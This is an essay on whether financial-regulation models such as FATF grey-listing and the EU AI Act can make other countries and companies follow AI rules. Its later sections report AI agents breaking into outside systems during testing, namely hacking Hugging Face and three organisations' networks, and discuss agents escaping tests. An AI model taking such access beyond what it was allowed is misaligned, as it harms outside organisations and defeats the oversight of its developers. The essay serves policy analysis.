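Other researchers found no significant loss from listing. Morse estimated in 2019 that listing cut bank lending to a country by about 15%, based on 656 observations. When the other researchers extended the data to 2,680 observations, that effect disappeared, and they found no effect on foreign direct investment either. They pointed out that banks can buy detailed reports on individual customers and don't need a list of countries.

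Grey-listing probably does reduce capital inflows in some countries, but the 7.6% figure looks high. The threat may work whatever the true figure is, because ministers who believe that grey-listing will hurt their economy have a reason to change the law. An AI list would start without the reputation that FATF took years to build.

### Laws on paper

A government can adopt a rule without enforcing it, which scholars call "mock compliance". Jones notes that regulators may deliberately ignore violations or lack the staff to find them. According to FATF, 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations by 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but many still applied them poorly.

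Banks also break the rules. Leaked files from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that staff had helped clients hide about €180 billion from tax authorities. A 2011 UN study estimated that governments seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. Morse reports that countries have fewer terrorist attacks after they adopt a strong law on terrorist financing, but she cautions that governments may take other security measures at the same time.

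Large countries can undo their reforms without being put on a FATF list. In 2016 FATF gave the United States a failing grade for letting people own companies anonymously. Congress passed a law against this in 2021, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. A year later, the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. FATF has never listed the United States. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia since the full-scale invasion in 2022, but FATF has not done so because its members decide by consensus.

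A government could fake compliance with AI rules even more easily, for example by opening a testing institute with three employees and no access to unreleased models. Evaluators would have to check what the institute had tested and whether it had ever delayed a release. The FATF evaluations that began in late 2025 similarly put more weight on whether a country's system works.

### Harm to charities and poor countries

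Banks may find it cheaper to drop customers in a small, risky country than to check them. Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now often have one, according to Morse, and Nauru and Vanuatu for a time had none willing to serve them. Anti-laundering rules are only partly responsible, since banks also withdrew because of the costs of Basel III. Morse (2020), in *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, found that the bank rules adopted after the 2008 crisis were associated with lower exports, because banks in rich countries offered less trade finance to weaker economies.

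The rules can also bring benefits. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) found that when countries strengthened their anti-money-laundering policies after a FATF evaluation, trade between countries fell by 4% on average, but foreign direct investment rose by 8%.

Charities that work in war zones have suffered because their payments look risky to banks. In a 2017 survey, about two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad reported trouble with their banks. Some governments have also used terrorist-financing laws against their critics. Shortly before Uganda's election in January 2021, the authorities froze the accounts of two civil-society groups over alleged terrorist financing, then unfroze them after the vote.

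AI rules enforced by companies could do similar damage. An American cloud provider might refuse to serve a start-up in Kampala because checking it would cost more than the start-up would ever pay.

### Who would do the banks' job in AI

In Fortune (2026), Shlomit Wagman, who spent years designing and evaluating FATF's standards, recommends FATF as a model for AI. She argues that it changed behaviour without a long treaty process because it shared the work between governments and private companies. The Responsible AI Institute earlier proposed that the G7's Hiroshima AI Process copy FATF's network of national units that investigate suspicious payments. AI safety institutes could do similar work on incident reports, but they can't cut off a developer's income or computing power.

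Cloud providers are the closest equivalent to banks because they deal with their customers continuously and can suspend one that breaks the rules. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. But Google and Meta train their own models, and Amazon and Microsoft own large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft would lose far more money by cutting off OpenAI than a bank loses by dropping a customer in Nauru. Cloud providers could therefore enforce rules on small developers but probably not on the largest ones. Alibaba could ignore these providers because it runs its own cloud business.

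Chip sellers have less control after a sale, unless the chip needs regular approval to keep working. Nvidia has to screen its buyers under American export controls, but smugglers still get chips into China.

Insurers would have their own reason to check safety, because they pay if something goes wrong. Many ports refuse ships without liability insurance, so insurers can demand repairs before a ship sails. No comparable law forces a frontier developer to buy insurance. In 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Even if the law required insurance, no insurer could cover the damage from a major catastrophe.

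Hospitals, banks and government departments look more promising. They buy AI continuously, and regulators can already penalise a hospital or bank that uses an unsafe supplier. Switching models is also usually easier than moving a bank account out of the dollar system. But customers can influence only the models a company wants to sell them, not those it is still testing.

### The Brookings proposal

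After the AI executives proposed common standards at Évian, Brookings urged the G7 to make them enforceable in the same way as Basel and FATF standards. It wrongly claimed that G7 leaders created the Basel Committee after the 2008 crisis, which makes this approach look much faster than it was. The committee agreed on a capital rule only 14 years after it was founded, and the FATF list that Morse studied began 21 years after FATF's founding.

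Brookings wants standards for how AI companies behave, including independent audits of their conduct and fair access to computing power for other developers. Brookings is right that such standards need enforcement, but it doesn't identify anyone in AI who could enforce them as banks enforce FATF's. If the G7 used Basel's method, each government would have to enforce the standards at home. The United States, which regulates most of these companies, has so far preferred voluntary testing.

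If the G7 copied FATF and published a grey list of countries that did not require audits of frontier developers, it could work on the UAE, which depends on American chips and cloud companies and wants foreign investors. China would be on the list, but its developers can rely on Chinese cloud providers and a large home market. The United States would also belong on the list, but the other members could not add it without its consent.

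A list of companies would suit AI better than a list of countries. The Financial Action Task Force grades countries partly because it could never examine every bank, but there are few enough frontier developers for evaluators to grade each one. Regulators could then require hospitals and banks to carry out extra checks before using a model from a company with a failing grade. The other six G7 members could do this without the United States, and a bank in Frankfurt would need a good reason to buy from a developer that had failed.

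## Whether European AI rules reach firms and states outside Europe

The EU is the only group of states with binding rules for companies that build general-purpose AI models, and nearly all the leading developers are based outside it. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, is therefore the most direct test so far of whether outsiders follow a coalition's AI rules.

The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document how it built the model, summarise the training data and respect copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test those models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

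The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* separates this legal reach from the other ways European rules spread. If OpenAI follows the Act when it serves customers in Paris, it is obeying local law. The rules reach further only if OpenAI also changes what it does for customers in Ohio, or if a parliament outside the EU copies them.

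### How the Brussels effect works

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the Brussels effect. Companies adopt the EU's rules worldwide because that is cheaper than running two versions of a product, and governments outside the EU then copy the law.

Bradford gives five conditions for companies to apply European rules outside Europe. The market must be large, the regulator capable and the rules stricter than elsewhere. Companies must also be unable to escape the rules by moving, which is the case when the law protects customers who live in Europe. Lastly, it must be hard or expensive to treat Europe separately. For example, if extending a safety feature from Europe to the rest of the world would cost a company €15 million a year, and maintaining a separate European version would cost €20 million, the company will extend the feature.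 If an engineer can switch it off outside Europe for almost nothing, the company probably won't.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) gives several reasons why governments outside the EU copy European rules. They may think the rules are good, and the EU may promote them in international bodies or reward copying through trade. Companies that already follow the European rules also have less to lose from a similar law at home.

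### The record of data protection

Most hopes that the AI Act will shape rules outside Europe rest on the example of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. By Greenleaf's counts, 89 countries had a data privacy law in early 2012, 120 in 2017 and 172 in early 2025. These totals include EU members, and many of the laws are older than the GDPR. Those older laws could still reflect EU influence, because the EU had had privacy rules since 1995. An earlier study by Greenleaf of about 30 laws outside Europe found that they had, on average, about seven of ten typically European features. Brazil passed its law less than three months after the GDPR took effect.

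EU privacy law gives other governments a reason to adopt similar protections. If the European Commission judges a country's privacy law adequate, companies can send Europeans' personal data there without extra safeguards. Japan agreed to additional protections before it received this status in 2019. The AI Act offers nothing similar, so a government that copies it gains no easier access to the European market.

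Companies responded to the GDPR less uniformly than its reputation suggests. Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites and found that even sites the law did not bind reduced their connections to outside technology firms, such as advertisers. Microsoft offered the main GDPR rights to customers worldwide. But Facebook moved 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones just before the law took effect. Two months later, more than 1,000 American news sites were still blocking European readers.

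Privacy policies show less influence from the AI Act than from the GDPR. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that chatbot developers around the world use the GDPR's vocabulary, but that only Mistral, a French company, cited the AI Act. This comparison may understate the AI Act's reach, because privacy policies are an unlikely place to mention AI safety rules and the GDPR had already applied for seven years.

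### The forecast from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung studied the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, which dealt mainly with "high-risk" uses such as medical devices and software that manages workers. They tentatively expected parts of the law to have both kinds of Brussels effect, with companies following the rules outside Europe and other governments copying them. They thought large American companies were especially likely to sell the European versions of their high-risk products elsewhere, because building two versions would mean splitting the design early and maintaining both. They saw only a modest chance that labels on AI-generated content would spread beyond Europe. They also thought China was more likely than the United States to copy European law.

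Alex Engler was more cautious in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), expecting many companies to separate their European operations from their other operations. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) doubts that any single template will prevail. Crum argues that AI is so uncertain, compared with the familiar problem privacy law addressed, that governments will try different rules and borrow whatever works.

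Nobody can check the main part of Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast yet, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The draft they studied had no special rules for general-purpose models, although they thought lawmakers might add some. Lawmakers later did, and those rules now matter most for frontier AI and have produced some evidence.

### Who signed the code of practice

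The Act states its duties for general-purpose models in broad terms. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The companies that had dropped off were not frontier developers. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer is on the list.

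Signing the GPAI Code of Practice has practical advantages. The European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus its checks on whether signatories follow the code. Signatories could also expect smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But signing does not prove compliance. Only an official European standard can create a legal presumption that a developer complies, and the standards bodies have not finished one for general-purpose AI models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

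All the leading American developers except Meta accepted at least the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is a good result for the EU. It is much weaker evidence of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, because the AI Act binds these developers in Europe whether they sign or not.

### What companies changed outside Europe

The clearest changes concern transparency. Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will put a hidden watermark in their text to comply with the Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Google and Meta promised in July 2026 to adopt watermarking and other transparency tools, and OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data. Readers anywhere can see those summaries. A watermark built into the model would also mark text written for a customer in Brazil, although a company could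 limit some kinds of watermark to Europe. Labelling has so far spread somewhat further than Siegmann and Anderljung expected.

It is harder to judge whether European rules on safety testing reach beyond Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing arguments. The first is that AI rules are easy to confine to Europe, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full risk assessments. The second is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so customising it for each market would cost too much. The second argument seems stronger for tests of dangerous abilities. If Google finds that a model can help make a pathogen and trains it to refuse, it has little reason to undo that work for American users.

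But the EU may not be the reason AI companies have safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote theirs before the EU's code of practice existed, and California now requires such policies too. The code also lets each company define how much risk it will accept. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development even though it had signed the code.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined the disclosures of 2,973 companies for signs that the EU AI Act influences firms outside Europe. Only 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those, or about 205 companies, cited the Act. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU. That is roughly 96 companies, or 3% of the sample, and about 34 of them were American.

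The Act binds any company whose AI Europeans use, so Hajdari's claim that these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow it can't be right for all of them. Citing a law is also easier than changing a product. The foundation itself calls the effect visible but "not yet broad-based".

### Products that Europe gets late or not at all

A company can also respond to strict rules by holding a product back. Google launched its chatbot Bard in 180 countries in May 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU. Meta's licences for its Llama 3.2 vision models and for Llama 4 excluded people and companies based in the EU. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones months late. Privacy and competition law caused most of these delays, and all of them began before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied.

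The Act could now cause further delays. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, Bertuzzi (2026) writes that some of the most advanced models may reach Europe a few weeks after other markets, but suggests that the wait might be worth it if Europeans can trust what they get.

That is a reasonable defence of the law as consumer protection, but it works less well for frontier risks. If OpenAI released a model in America while it finished its European paperwork, criminals could use the model against a German hospital from the first day. Delaying the European launch also wouldn't stop an agent from escaping during testing. To reduce those dangers, the EU has to change what a developer does before its first release anywhere.

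### What other governments copied

| Place | Status | Similar to the EU | Different from the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Risk categories, a compute threshold, duties on developers | Threshold ten times higher, tiny fines, no incident reporting in the law |
| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Risk categories, risk assessment, incident reporting | Still a bill in July 2026, and weaker than the first draft |
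| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | Risk categories, banned uses, checks on high-risk systems | Aimed mostly at AI applications |
| Japan | In force since 2025 | General aims such as transparency | Promotes AI and has no fines for developers |
| California | In force since January 2026 | A compute threshold, safety frameworks, incident reporting | Covers only catastrophic risks, with a threshold ten times higher |

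South Korea's law is the closest to the European one for frontier models. Of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU and Korea use a capability threshold and let an authority designate further models. But CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* puts the largest Korean fine at 30 million won, about €21,000. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million, nearly 30,000 times the Korean maximum. The Korean government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

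Brazil copied the EU's privacy law within months, but its AI bill has been before its Congress since 2023. Industry lobbying has already weakened the bill's rules for high-risk AI, according to CEPA. Kenya, Nigeria and Chile have also drafted strict duties for developers, but none had passed them by the end of July 2026. Switzerland chose to amend its existing laws, while Norway, which applies most of the EU's single-market rules, is adopting the EU's AI Act.

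Companies' own safety policies, which the European code also draws on, probably influenced California's SB 53 more than EU rules did. The "critical safety incidents" that the law requires developers to report to the state have no direct European equivalent. This looks more like the mutual borrowing that Crum predicted than like a Brussels effect.

Schwab and colleagues provide the best overall measure. They examined 101 laws, guidelines and strategies from 20 jurisdictions, all in force or proposed by July 2026. Sixteen of the jurisdictions address at least three of four subjects: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. However, only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions requires a model developer to test its model or report a serious incident. The study leaves out the United States and China, and its categories come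 partly from the AI Act, which makes the EU look more thorough. Even so, the governments it covers have mostly adopted the EU's vocabulary without its obligations.

A copied law can also suit its new country poorly. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports the criticism that poorer countries differ from Europe in their social norms, economies and ability to enforce such laws. Defenders of the Act can reply that two years is a short time. The GDPR built on 20 years of European privacy law, and even CEPA expects that a serious AI accident could lead governments to look for an existing law to copy.

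### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, restrict sales and impose fines. A lawyer told The Next Web that refusing a request or blocking an evaluation is an offence in itself. The Office has limited resources, so it also plans to use a panel of scientists and specialist AI safety firms.

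The prospect of these powers may have helped the Commission even before they took effect. In spring 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic had not yet offered access to its Mythos model. A Commission spokesman said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once it could enforce the law, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic agreed to give access in June, after months of European requests. The American order that month against foreign access to Mythos 5 showed how easily Washington could undo such an agreement.

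Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office also looked into the summer's break-ins, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three organisations' systems during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

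The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It has not yet fined a developer under these rules, so nobody knows whether it would use its full powers against an American company.

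### Delays and pressure from Washington

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, as part of what Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2025) describes as a plan to ease the compliance burden. The Commission cited delays in the technical standards that companies need in order to know how to comply. Three months earlier, Crum had reported that American pressure and complaints from European companies and politicians were pushing the Commission to consider a pause. Both explanations are plausible. The delay gives other governments a reason to wait before copying rules that Europe has not yet tried.

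The duties on general-purpose models stayed in place despite American objections. In August 2025 the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under a separate competition law in July 2026, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American business.

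If the Commission gives way, it will probably do so quietly, with a long investigation or a small fine. The AI Office's actions so far suggest the Commission will not give way, since the office began demanding information three weeks after it gained its powers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that campaigners have urged European leaders to support full enforcement. However, the EU gave way in the aviation dispute, and it would have far more to lose from American tariffs than it did then.

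### Models that never leave the company

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers therefore think it doesn't cover an agent that escapes during a test, even if the agent then attacks an outside organisation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the summer's break-ins as a test of whether the Act covers such escapes.

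Supporters of an investigation answer that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly support this view, because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. If OpenAI already sells a model in Europe, the Commission can argue that OpenAI must also manage that model's risks in its own laboratory.

The argument is weaker for a model that OpenAI never offers to Europeans. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, excludes a model used purely for a company's internal work, as long as that work isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that hacking a hospital's computers affects its patients' rights, but only after the model had escaped.

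California addresses the internal use of AI models more directly than the EU does. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The companies still carry out the assessments themselves, but California can ask about unreleased models. The EU could close much of the gap by copying that rule.
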